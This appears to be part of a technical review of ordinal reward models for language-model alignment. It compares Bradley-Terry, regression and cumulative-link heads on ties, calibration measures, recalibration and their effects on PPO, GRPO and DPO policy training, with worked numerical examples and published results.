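Including some ties in the training data improved accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset by one or two points, but had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy. Training only on ties fails, as expected, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

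With 75% ties, only 8,192 pairs have a winner, yet the models did about as well as when all 32,768 pairs had one. Either ties are nearly as informative as wins, or 8,192 wins were already enough. Training on those 8,192 pairs alone would distinguish the two explanations. The answer matters for HelpSteer2-Preference because an ordinal head can keep the tied pairs that Bradley-Terry training discards.

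### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

A fair comparison would train plain Bradley-Terry, scalar regression and an ordinal head on the same labels, which graded comparisons make possible. Bradley-Terry would use only the sign of each grade, the ordinal head would use the grade itself, and regression would fit the reward difference to the grade as a number from −3 to 3, using squared error. If the ordinal head beat regression, the gain would come from the learned spacing or the logistic error model. If both beat Bradley-Terry equally, the gain would come from the strength grades. Single ratings allow a similar test between regression and an ordered logit trained on identical ratings.

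The developer should run the comparison once without ties for any method, and once with ties for the methods that can use them. Otherwise a gain from extra data could look like a gain from the head. All three methods should start from the same language model and have the same number of settings to search, counting the constants in any heuristic as settings. Each method should train until its validation accuracy stops improving, since a fixed number of updates could favour whichever loss learns fastest. The developer should also use the same rule to choose a checkpoint for every method, and should not exclude unstable periods for only one of them.

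A reliable comparison requires repeated runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point difference on RewardBench with 80% power takes about 9 runs per method, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 35. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* used five seeds across more than 12,000 runs, but to answer other questions. Training only the head on a frozen network would make many runs practical, although the results might not hold for full training.

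The test should include held-out human comparisons as well as public benchmarks. Part of RewardBench's hard chat category treats GPT-4's judgments as correct. Wang and colleagues' best model trailed a leading competitor by at most 2.2 points on the parts with human labels but by 10.8 to 19.2 on the parts GPT-4 labelled. The labels may be sound, since Ahrabian and colleagues had people recheck 50 tasks their best models often failed and found 98% agreement. But GPT-4 and human annotators may still judge responses by different criteria, and a head trained on human grades should be judged mainly on how well it predicts human preferences.

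## Are ordinal reward models better calibrated?

The evidence so far doesn't show that ordinal heads are better calibrated than other reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues say their framework gives "substantially better-calibrated models" than standard Bradley-Terry, but they report no standard measure of calibration. They rely on the size of ranking errors and the accuracy of predicted grades, and the scale of the rewards can distort both. Recalibrating an existing model with a small number of human labels is an alternative that takes fewer resources than adding a new head.

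### Three targets

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For instance, the first response should win about 80% of the pairs in which the model gives it an 80% chance of winning. A reward model can make several kinds of prediction, and it may be calibrated well for one and badly for another.

The simplest prediction is the probability that one response wins. Bradley-Terry gives this probability directly, and a head trained on graded comparisons gives it as the combined probability of the positive grades, excluding ties.

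An ordinal head also predicts a distribution over grades. If it gives "much better" a probability of 10% in each of 1,000 pairs, annotators should choose that grade for about 100 of them. A head can correctly predict how often each response wins and still predict "much better" twice as often as annotators choose it.

With ratings, a developer may also want a score to mean the same thing for every kind of prompt. In the earlier five-grade example, the head gave every response with a score of 0.8 an expected grade of 3.33. Suppose essays with that score actually average 3.6 and computer programs average 3.0. The head would look calibrated on a roughly even mixture of the two, but a cut-off at 0.8 would be too strict for essays and too lenient for programs. Comparing scores across prompts in this way makes no sense for a head trained only on comparisons within prompts, because the constant added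 to each prompt's rewards is arbitrary.

### Four measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of wins:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |average prediction in bin − share of wins in bin|

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability of a win and o is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Log loss is the average of −log q, where q is the predicted probability of the actual outcome. Lower is better for both.

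Suppose a model makes predictions for 100 pairs. In 50 of them it gives its favoured response a 90% chance, and that response wins 40 times. In the other 50 it gives its favoured response a 60% chance, and that response wins 30 times. The model is overconfident in the first group and calibrated in the second.

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.609 |
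| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Always predicting 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless, so a low ECE is not enough to show that a model is useful. The Brier score and log loss also improve when a model separates the clear cases from the close ones. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model gives the preferred response a 0.1% chance of winning, that pair adds almost 1 to the total Brier score but 6.9 to the total log loss.

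The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to grades by adding up the squared errors at all the thresholds. Thuy and colleagues used a class-balanced form of it. Suppose one head predicts a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, and another predicts a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3. If the annotator gives a 5, both heads have a log loss of 1.20, but the ranked probability score is 0.49 for the first and 1.96 for the second, because 4 is much closer to 5 than 1 is.

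| Measure | Probability of a win | Distribution over grades | Meaning of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Yes | One grade or threshold at a time | Yes, computed separately for each kind of prompt |
| Brier score | Yes | One grade or threshold at a time | Only mixed with other errors |
| Log loss | Yes | Yes, but ignores the distance between grades | Only mixed with other errors |
| Ranked probability score | Same as the Brier score | Yes, including distance | Only mixed with other errors |

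Benchmarks usually list the better response first. If a developer computes the ECE with each pair only in that order, the first response wins 100% of the time in every bin, and the ECE is meaningless. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, therefore counts each pair in both orders.

Measured calibration also depends on the test data. Each RewardBench pair has a designated winner, even though real readers often disagree. A model that correctly predicts that 70% of people would prefer a response will look underconfident on a benchmark where that response always wins. The HelpSteer labels have a milder version of this problem because selecting and averaging the annotations removed some of the disagreement. A head calibrated to those labels would probably understate how much individual readers disagree.

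### Smaller errors or smaller rewards?

Afsharrad and colleagues compared plain Bradley-Terry with the symmetric ordinal head on the RewardBench pairs that each model ranked wrongly. They define the error margin as the reward of the worse response minus the reward of the better one. The average margin was 3.827 for Bradley-Terry and 0.501 for the ordinal head, 87% lower, and the largest fell from about 20 to about 2.5. They conclude that the ordinal head makes its errors with low confidence and on ambiguous pairs.

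However, the two models measure reward on different scales. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by 8 would not change any ranking, but it would reduce the largest error margin to 2.5 and the average to 0.478, slightly below the ordinal head's. Dividing by 1,000 would make the errors look negligible.

The ordinal head should produce smaller rewards because the threshold penalty limits them and because, for most grades, the ordinal loss is minimized at a finite gap, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss. Both effects shrink the margins on correctly ranked pairs as well as on errors, so the model also becomes less confident when it is right.

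Afsharrad and colleagues also describe Bradley-Terry's error distribution as heavy-tailed and the ordinal head's as tightly concentrated, but the two tails extend about equally far relative to the average error. The largest error is about 5.2 times the average for Bradley-Terry and about 5.0 times the average for the ordinal head.

The Bradley-Terry model does seem overconfident. If its reward differences are read as log odds, every wrongly ranked pair adds more than its error margin to the log loss. The 433 errors alone therefore contribute at least 0.55 to the average over RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. A model with the same accuracy that always gave its preferred response an 85.5% chance of being the better one would have a log loss of 0.41. But this doesn't show that the ordinal head is better calibrated, because a model that is too cautious about everything could also have small error margins.

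Dividing each model's average error margin by its average absolute reward difference over all pairs, correctly ranked or not, would give a fairer comparison. If that average difference were 8 for Bradley-Terry and 1 for the ordinal head, the normalised error margins would be 0.48 and 0.50, and the ordinal head would lose its advantage. The paper doesn't report this figure. A more complete test would be to fit one scale factor for each model on a separate set of pairs and then compare log loss on new pairs, since log loss also takes correctly ranked pairs into account.

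It would also help to know the error margin of an ordinal head trained without the penalty, such as the one on HelpSteer3 whose rewards kept growing. If that margin is large too, most of the 87% reduction probably came from the penalty.

The penalty may even harm calibration. In the earlier calculation from the HelpSteer2-Preference grade counts, a penalty weight of 0.1 lowered the outermost threshold from 2.40 to 1.05. A head that gave every response the same reward would then assign "much better" a probability of 26% in each direction, compared with an observed share of 8.3%. A trained head can partly offset this through its rewards, but a developer who needs accurate grade probabilities should still refit the thresholds without the penalty after training.

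### Adding thresholds afterwards

A developer could also train a reward model with one of the older losses and add thresholds later. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by freezing three reward models trained on HelpSteer2 and fitting six thresholds to their reward differences. They compared the resulting grade predictions on 448 test pairs with those of an ordinal head that learned its thresholds during training.

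In the table, the mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and actual grades. The last two rows show the results of predicting the same grade for every pair, calculated from the label frequencies that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal head, trained jointly | 1.060 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
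| Soft label, thresholds added | 1.725 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Margin, thresholds added | 2.181 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Scaled, thresholds added | 2.667 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Always 0 (sign shows which position won) | 1.40 | 21.9% | 55.2% | 83.4% |
| Always +1 (winner always listed first) | 0.83 | 33.3% | 83.4% | 100% |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that adding thresholds after training can't recover what joint training learns. But badly fitted thresholds are a more likely explanation for their results. All three comparison models did worse on every measure than always predicting 0, and two of them predicted the exact grade less often than random guessing among the seven grades would (14.3%). Yet these reward models had learned something about quality, since models trained with the same losses ranked most RewardBench pairs correctly.

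Whether the ordinal head beats a constant prediction depends on the sign convention. The paper writes each reward difference as the winner's reward minus the loser's, which would make every grade zero or positive, but it also uses grades from −3 to +3. If the sign shows which position won, the ordinal head clearly beats the constant prediction. If the winner always comes first, predicting "slightly better" every time would do better than the ordinal head. The first reading seems more natural for a seven-grade scale, but the paper doesn't specify the convention.

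One problem with the fitting procedure is that it uses the frozen rewards in the ordered logit without fitting a slope. This assumes that annotators' judgments have the same amount of random error on every model's scale, but Bradley-Terry rewards can be on a much larger scale.

In the earlier seven-grade example, multiplying the rewards and thresholds by 8 would raise the loss for a pair graded +3 from 2.13 to 16. Fitting avoids such losses by moving the thresholds away from the positions that would best separate the grades.

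Adding a slope b fixes the problem:

P(z ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − b × s)

If the rewards are 8 times as large, b is an eighth as large, and the predictions stay the same. This takes only one more parameter.

A mismatch in scale probably isn't the only problem. For every grade, the soft-label loss is lowest at a finite reward gap of at most 2.94, so its rewards shouldn't be far out of scale. Yet the thresholds added to the soft-label model predicted the exact grade for only 14.7% of the training pairs used to fit them, and came within one grade for 51.6%. Always predicting 0 would again have done better. The fitting may have stopped too early. It ran for 100 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01, and if each pass was a single update, the thresholds may not have moved far from their starting values.

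The choice of fitting data may have made things worse. The frozen models had already trained on the same pairs for five passes, so their reward differences probably matched those grades better than they would match new ones. It would be better to fit the slope and thresholds on held-out pairs, and to refit the jointly trained head the same way, since that head also learned its thresholds from pairs the network had partly memorised.

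Exact accuracy and mean absolute error don't measure calibration. They depend only on which grade the head predicts, so a correct prediction counts the same whether the head gave it a probability of 30% or 90%. The ordinal head predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of its training pairs but only 29.7% of its test pairs. If its probabilities reflect how well it fitted the training data, they are too confident on new data. The threshold penalty has the opposite effect, so the head could be overconfident or underconfident overall. Log loss and the ranked probability score on the 448 test pairs would test this more directly.

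The paper's summary also cites 85% accuracy within one grade on held-out data, a figure from HelpSteer3. The equivalent figure for HelpSteer2 is the 72.5% in the table. The difference may reflect how the grades are distributed in each dataset, so the HelpSteer3 figure should be compared with the accuracy of a constant prediction on HelpSteer3.

### Calibration of quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports ECE for its model, which predicts ratings from 1 to 9. The paper groups the ratings into bad, normal and good, and compares the model's predictions for RewardBench responses with quality labels verified by GPT-4o and people.

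| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, not trained as a reward model | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| With region flooding | 90.90% | 5.18% |

These improvements are large, but the baseline is an ordinary language model, so they show that reward training helps, not that ordinal training helps more than Bradley-Terry training. The table omits a Bradley-Terry model of the same size that was trained for the paper's other experiments. A Bradley-Terry model's rewards have no built-in boundaries between bad, normal and good, so the comparison would require fitting two thresholds and a slope on labelled responses.

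The further drop from 10.62% to 5.18% with region flooding isn't surprising, because that method trains on the same kind of quality labels. GPT-4o supplied most of them and also helped verify the test labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning GPT-4o's standards. A fair comparison would train a Bradley-Terry model on the same quality labels.

The paper says that region flooding prevents overconfidence, but the figures are also consistent with the flooded model being about as confident as untrained Qwen and better calibrated because it is more accurate. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin. If that holds for all three models, average confidence would be 96.3% for untrained Qwen, 91.7% after ordinal training and 96.1% with region flooding.

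The table also shows why it matters to separate the targets. On RewardBench, region flooding improved the prediction of quality levels but lowered ranking accuracy. A developer who filters responses by quality might accept the lower ranking accuracy, but one who only needs to pick the better of two responses should not.

In another test, experts chose 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The basic model generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5, and region flooding moved the good scores to 7–9 and the bad scores to 1–3. This makes an absolute cut-off easier to use, but the test included no mediocre responses. A model that also pushed mediocre responses to the extremes would have done equally well on this test but been badly calibrated in practice.

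### Recalibrating an existing model

Bradley-Terry models can be reasonably well calibrated without an ordinal head. *RewardUQ* trained models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with a Bradley-Terry loss on datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. Their win probabilities typically had an ECE below 0.10 on RewardBench. The ECE of 5.18% above refers to quality levels, so the two figures are not comparable.

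These results are probably better than a developer would get by default. *RewardUQ* chose its training settings partly for calibration, with a maximum ECE of 0.05 on validation data. Most of the models also average several sets of rewards, for example from 20 small heads, and all of them trained for only one pass through the data. *RewardUQ* still notes signs of overconfidence and suggests that larger models are more overconfident. But its results show that a reward model need not be as overconfident as the Bradley-Terry model in the error-margin experiment.

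The simplest remedy for an overconfident model is to multiply all its reward differences by one slope, fitted on held-out comparisons. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the best slope, about 0.65, lowers the 90% predictions to 81% and the 60% predictions to 57%, reducing the ECE from 0.05 to 0.02. The ranking doesn't change. Some error remains because the model was overconfident in only one of the two groups, but the slope adjusts both.

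*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordered logit to recalibrate language models that act as judges. The method first finds the latent score and thresholds that best reproduce the probabilities a judge gives to each rating. It then fits a second ordered logit that predicts human ratings from this score, with a new slope and new thresholds. For a five-grade scale, the second step needs only five parameters. A reward model could skip the first step because it already produces a score.

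The experiments used six judges and two datasets. BigGen Bench has 2,780 responses that people rated on a five-grade scale, and the sample from Chatbot Arena has 5,000 comparisons, each ending in a win, a loss or a tie. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the correction on 20 to 320 human labels and repeated each experiment with 10 random samples. Averaged over the judges, the corrected predictions were consistently better than the raw ones on log loss, calibration error and accuracy.

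The correction also matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression on the judges' raw probabilities, with the clearest advantage on BigGen Bench. A version that ignored the order of the grades did about as well as the ordered logit. Assuming one slope for every threshold therefore did no visible harm here, though a more flexible model would have been unlikely to do better with at most 320 labels.

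Maia Polo and colleagues also simulated cases where the relation between the judge's score and the human score isn't the straight line that the method assumes. The predicted probabilities of human grades were off by an average of 0.002 with a straight line, 0.025 with a mild curve, and 0.077 with a curve four times as strong.

A slope and new thresholds can't correct a score that means different things for different responses. The study found large differences of this kind between judges and people, especially for length. On Chatbot Arena, when people valued two responses equally but one was a standard deviation longer on the length measure, the judges' latent scores for the longer one were 0.54 (GPT-4.1) to 2.05 (GPT-4.1-nano) lower. Adding length and other features to the correction improved log loss on both datasets, although the slope and thresholds alone gave most of the total improvement.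 Unlike a slope, these extra terms can change which response ranks higher.

Recalibrating a Bradley-Terry model gives a stronger baseline for ordinal heads than the threshold fitting that Afsharrad and colleagues tested. It needs few labels, works with rewards on any scale, and produces the same kind of grade probabilities as an ordinal head. If a developer refits a slope and thresholds for both models on the same held-out labels, any remaining difference in log loss comes from the scores. Joint training might still produce better scores, since the network learns from the grades and not just from which response won, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

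## What does a policy learn from an ordinal reward?

A policy learns from one number per response. If the head was trained on graded comparisons, that number is the network's raw output and the thresholds aren't used, so ordinal training can affect the policy only by changing the score. If the head was trained on ratings, the developer can also convert its score into an expected grade or the probability of a high grade. This conversion doesn't change which candidate response scores highest, but it does affect reinforcement learning.

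The claims in this section come mostly from mathematics rather than experiments. No published experiment appears to have used a cumulative-link head as the reward for PPO or GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. Afsharrad and colleagues trained no policies and reported no results for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The closest evidence comes from policies trained with margins or weights based on preference strength.

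### From score to reward

Thresholds learned from comparisons apply only to differences between responses. To use them in the reward, a developer would have to choose a reference response for each prompt and calculate the expected grade when the policy's response is compared with it. In the earlier seven-grade example, a response whose reward is 1 above the reference's would have an expected grade of 0.84 on the scale from −3 to +3. However, once the policy is much better than the reference, nearly every response has an expected grade close to +3.

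With ratings, the thresholds apply to each response directly. A response's grade is 1 plus the number of thresholds it exceeds, so its expected grade is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of exceeding each one:

expected grade = 1 + Σₖ σ(s − ζₖ)

For the five-grade example with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, a score of 0.8 gives a reward of 1 + 0.943 + 0.786 + 0.450 + 0.154 = 3.33. Each logistic term has slope σ(1 − σ), which is largest at the term's threshold and falls toward zero on either side. The table compares this reward with the probability of a 4 or 5 and with the logarithm of that probability.

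| Score | Expected grade | Slope | P(4 or 5) | Slope | Slope of log P(4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 3.33 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 0.21 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 4.96 | 0.04 | 0.993 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The slopes matter even though reinforcement learning doesn't differentiate the reward model, because they determine how much the rewards of the policy's sampled responses differ. Raising the score by 0.1 raises the expected grade by 0.06 near a score of 0.8, but by only 0.004 near a score of 6. Unlike the log probability, which flattens only at the top of the scale, the expected grade also flattens at the bottom, so it gives little guidance to a policy whose responses are all terrible.

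The expected grade and a scalar regression head both estimate the average rating, so an ordinal head with this reward differs from regression only in how it computes the estimate. A developer who doesn't accept equal spacing can assign other values to the grades, for example by making the step from 1 to 2 worth ten times as much as each other step. As long as the values rise with the grade, this changes the distances between responses but not their order.

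### Selection and training use the score differently

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the responses. The expected grade always rises with the score, so selecting by either one picks the same response. The one practical exception is when rounding creates a tie. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the expected grades for scores of 7 and 10 both round to 5.

This holds only when a single score determines the reward. Suppose a developer adds the outputs of two heads, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and both have the example's thresholds. One response scores 6 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, and another scores 3 on both. The first has the higher total score, 6.8 to 6, but the second has the higher total expected grade, 8.93 to 8.30, because extra points above the top threshold add little to the expected grade.

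Training usually penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, the model that training started from. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference. The best possible policy then multiplies the reference's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out, the difference between two responses' rewards equals β times the difference between their log-probability ratios, each comparing the trained policy with the reference. The policy therefore depends on the distances between rewards as well as their order.

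For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability and β is 1.

| Score | Expected grade | Probability after training on the score | Probability after training on the expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.33 | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 4.76 | 11.9% | 40.5% |
| 6 | 4.96 | 87.7% | 49.7% |

Changing β can't make the expected grade produce the same policy as the score. To restore the 7.4 to 1 odds between the top two responses, β would have to fall to about 0.10, but the odds of the middle response over the bottom one would then be about a million to 1 instead of 25 to 1.

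If β is 1, training on log P(4 or 5) multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by its chance of getting a 4 or 5. By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is the reference policy conditioned on an annotator awarding a 4 or 5. If β is 0.1, it is the reference policy conditioned on ten independent annotators all awarding a 4 or 5.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tested a reward of the same form, log σ(r − reference value), with a different reference value for each prompt. The transformation did not improve alignment when all prompts shared one reference value. According to the paper, rewards saturate too early if the reference value is too low, and the transformation has almost no effect if it is too high. An ordinal head trained on ratings also uses the same threshold for every prompt, so its rewards could saturate too early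 on easy prompts, while the transformation could have almost no effect on hard ones. However, the ordinal head's threshold has a consistent meaning across prompts, and there is no reason to expect this of a constant on a Bradley-Terry scale.

Subtracting a constant from all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, and *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* found that doing this alone left performance unchanged. The arbitrary constants in a comparison-trained head are therefore harmless when the raw score is the reward. But they matter if the developer applies a logistic function to the score, because the constant then determines where the reward flattens.

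The scale of the rewards matters too, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The threshold penalty in the method of Afsharrad and colleagues limits the size of the rewards, and therefore how far a policy moves at a given β. If an ordinal head and a Bradley-Terry model use the same β, the policy with the larger rewards will move further, regardless of which head is better. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each head.

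The distances are also where an ordinal head could help most. In the earlier example of two responses that differ only in length, the Bradley-Terry reward gap keeps growing, so the policy would eventually almost never give the longer response. An ordinal head would keep the gap near 1, and with β at 1 the policy would favour the shorter response by only 2.7 to 1. But developers often use a much smaller β. At 0.01, which Wang and colleagues used for their best policy, the optimal policy would choose the shorter response practically every time even with a gap of 1. In practice, training stops long before the policy reaches this optimum, so the size of the updates may matter more than the optimum itself.

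### Normalising within a group

Some algorithms sample several responses to each prompt and compare their rewards. In the version of REINFORCE that Wang and colleagues used, the policy gives four responses, and the update for each depends on its reward minus the average of the other three. GRPO instead subtracts the group's average and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The table applies both methods to four responses near the top of the five-grade scale.

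| Score | Expected grade | Minus the others' average (score) | Minus the others' average (expected grade) | Normalised (score) | Normalised (expected grade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.90 | −1.00 | −0.058 | −1.34 | −1.52 |
| 5.5 | 4.94 | −0.33 | −0.008 | −0.45 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 4.96 | 0.33 | 0.023 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 6.5 | 4.98 | 1.00 | 0.043 | 1.34 | 1.12 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the expected grade produces updates about one-twentieth the size of those from the score, so the policy nearly stops learning from responses that are already good. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the updates to almost their original size. After division, the flattening meant to reduce the incentive to chase very high scores does little more than make the differences among the best responses somewhat smaller than those among the worst.

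The division also removes information that the ordinal head learned. Suppose the responses to one prompt differ in reward by 0.1 and the responses to another by 3. After normalisation, both groups produce updates of the same size, even though annotators can't reliably notice a difference of 0.1. Grades can still affect the order and relative spacing of responses within each group, but not how much each prompt counts relative to others. A developer who wants "much better" to count for more than "slightly better" should therefore not divide by each group's standard deviation.

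### Ordinal DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy without a separate reward model, treats β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the reward, where π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference. Afsharrad and colleagues derive an ordinal version by using this reward in their loss. The latent score becomes

s = β[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))]

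and the rest of the loss stays the same, including the penalty on the thresholds. The policy and thresholds train together. At each step, training computes the probability of both responses under both policies. Once training ends, the developer discards the thresholds and keeps the policy.

The slope of the loss shows how this would differ from ordinary DPO. In the table, a positive number means training widens the gap in favour of the preferred response, and a negative number means training narrows it. The thresholds are again ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

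| Current gap s | Tie | Slightly better | Better | Much better | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.74 | −0.44 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

At the start of training, ordinal DPO would act much like the scaled loss, with "much better" pairs pushing the policy about twice as hard as "slightly better" ones. Later, it would pull the policy back on pairs where the gap has become too wide for the pair's grade, which ordinary DPO never does.

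Afsharrad and colleagues leave testing to future work. They write that DPO's convergence guarantees carry over if the thresholds are regularised, but they don't prove it. Chen and colleagues trained policies on data with ties using what amounts to a three-grade version with fixed thresholds, so learned thresholds and grades of strength remain untested.

The thresholds may be difficult to learn because the policy and the reference are identical at the start, so every gap is zero. At that point the thresholds can reflect only how often annotators used each grade, and they would have to adjust again as the gaps grow. Response length could also cause trouble. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the same average change per token produces a larger gap for longer responses, while the thresholds are the same for all lengths.

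### Margins, prompt scales and length

The closest policy experiment to ordinal DPO is uncertainty-normalized margin DPO (UNM-DPO), the method from Khorasani and colleagues that combines fixed margins of 1, 2 and 3 with a learned scale for each prompt. Its objectives are not ordinal likelihoods, so its results bear on the value of strength labels rather than on cumulative-link models. The main version minimises

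−log σ((s − m)/q)

where s is the same gap as above, oriented toward the preferred response, m is the margin for the grade and q is the prompt's scale. The best-performing version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. It then multiplies by the median response length in the training data, 364.5 tokens, to keep the numbers on a similar scale.

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 for 150 updates, covering about half of its 36,299 comparisons. A separate reward model judged the policy's responses against those of a policy trained with ordinary DPO, with ties counted as half a win. The full method won 68.00% on a set of 400 prompts and 65.31% on another 800. The second figure is fairer because the team had used the first set to choose between versions. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's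 responses with GPT-4-Turbo's. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.62% for the full method and 16.39% for DPO.

The experiments include most of the combinations needed to separate the three ingredients. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Training | 400 prompts | 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.4 |
| Margin | 58.1 | 54.8 | 15.7 |
| Margin and scale | 59.4 | 55.8 | 17.0 |
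| Margin and length normalisation | 62.0 | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| All three | 68.0 | 65.3 | 21.6 |

Only the margin uses the grades directly, and its effect is modest. Its win rate was 54.8% on the larger set, but it did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. In the same experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, its win rate was only 50.6%. Two other ways of using the grades did no better with the larger model, with win rates of 52.8% for a margin three-quarters as large and 45.8% for soft labels.

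Most of the improvement appeared only when the learned scale and length normalisation were used together. On the 800 prompts, the scale added 1.1 points without length normalisation and 8.8 points with it. These two gains aren't quite comparable, because the version without length normalisation reused a scale learned with the smaller model. In a direct comparison of the two length-normalised policies, the one with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time.

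No run used length normalisation without margins, so it is unclear how much of the full method's performance comes from the strength labels. SimPO, which also averages over tokens but ignores the strength labels, won 58.9% on the 800 prompts, slightly more than the 56.6% for margins with length normalisation, though it did worse on AlpacaEval, at 15.3%. The full method uses the labels a second time when its scale network learns from how far the gaps fall from the margins.

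The scale may work by giving some prompts more weight, whether or not annotators' grades on them varied. For a "much better" pair at the start of training, the loss gradient is about five times as large when q is 0.5 as when q is 2. In an earlier version, Khorasani and colleagues trained the scale network to predict how much annotators' grades varied. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation on held-out prompts. The resulting 1-billion-parameter policy still had a 54.4% win rate against DPO on 800 prompts, and 55.1% when they repeated training with another seed.

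The full method also used far more computation than DPO. Training the five auxiliary policies took 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final policy. The main results come from one seed, although earlier versions gave similar results with two. The DPO policy won 59.4% of comparisons with the original model, so the full method wasn't just beating a policy that training had damaged.

### When better ranking doesn't give a better policy

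Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that preference strength can help a policy in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score the responses, and repeated each experiment with six seeds. One method uses the difference between two responses' scores as the margin. Another needs only a judgment of which of two preferences is stronger, and requires the stronger pair's gap to exceed the weaker pair's. They chose which preferences to compare either at random or with an "iterative" rule that gives every preference equal representation.

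| Training | Accuracy on new pairs | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Scaled loss | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |

Margins based on scores beat a constant margin by 6.4 points, with an uncertainty of about 1 point, so the information about preference strength helped beyond the effect of having a margin. The reward model that judged the responses was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it could favour policies trained on UltraFeedback scores, but an independent reward model gave the same ordering. On AlpacaEval, the difference between the two kinds of margin was within the uncertainty.

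Chittepu and colleagues found that the policy that ranked new pairs most accurately, the iterative version, did not write the best responses. It got more of the weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones, which they suspect harmed its writing. Its accuracy rose slightly when they replaced the strength labels with random ones, so the labels probably weren't responsible for its high accuracy. Ordinal heads with similar benchmark accuracy may therefore produce different policies. A head could improve the policy by getting the large differences right, even if it ranked no more pairs correctly.

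### The policies trained on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues trained policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They ran three versions of DPO directly on the graded comparisons, and PPO and REINFORCE with their best reward model, which combined regression with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. GPT-4 models judged the responses. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the other two columns are win rates in percent.

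| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO with scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The three versions of DPO that Wang and colleagues compare differ by at most 0.7 points on AlpacaEval, where each score has a standard error of about 1.7, and by 0.3 on Arena Hard, where the margin of error is about 3. They say the scaled version did best and take this as evidence for modelling preference strength, but any benefit from the grades was too small for these tests to detect.

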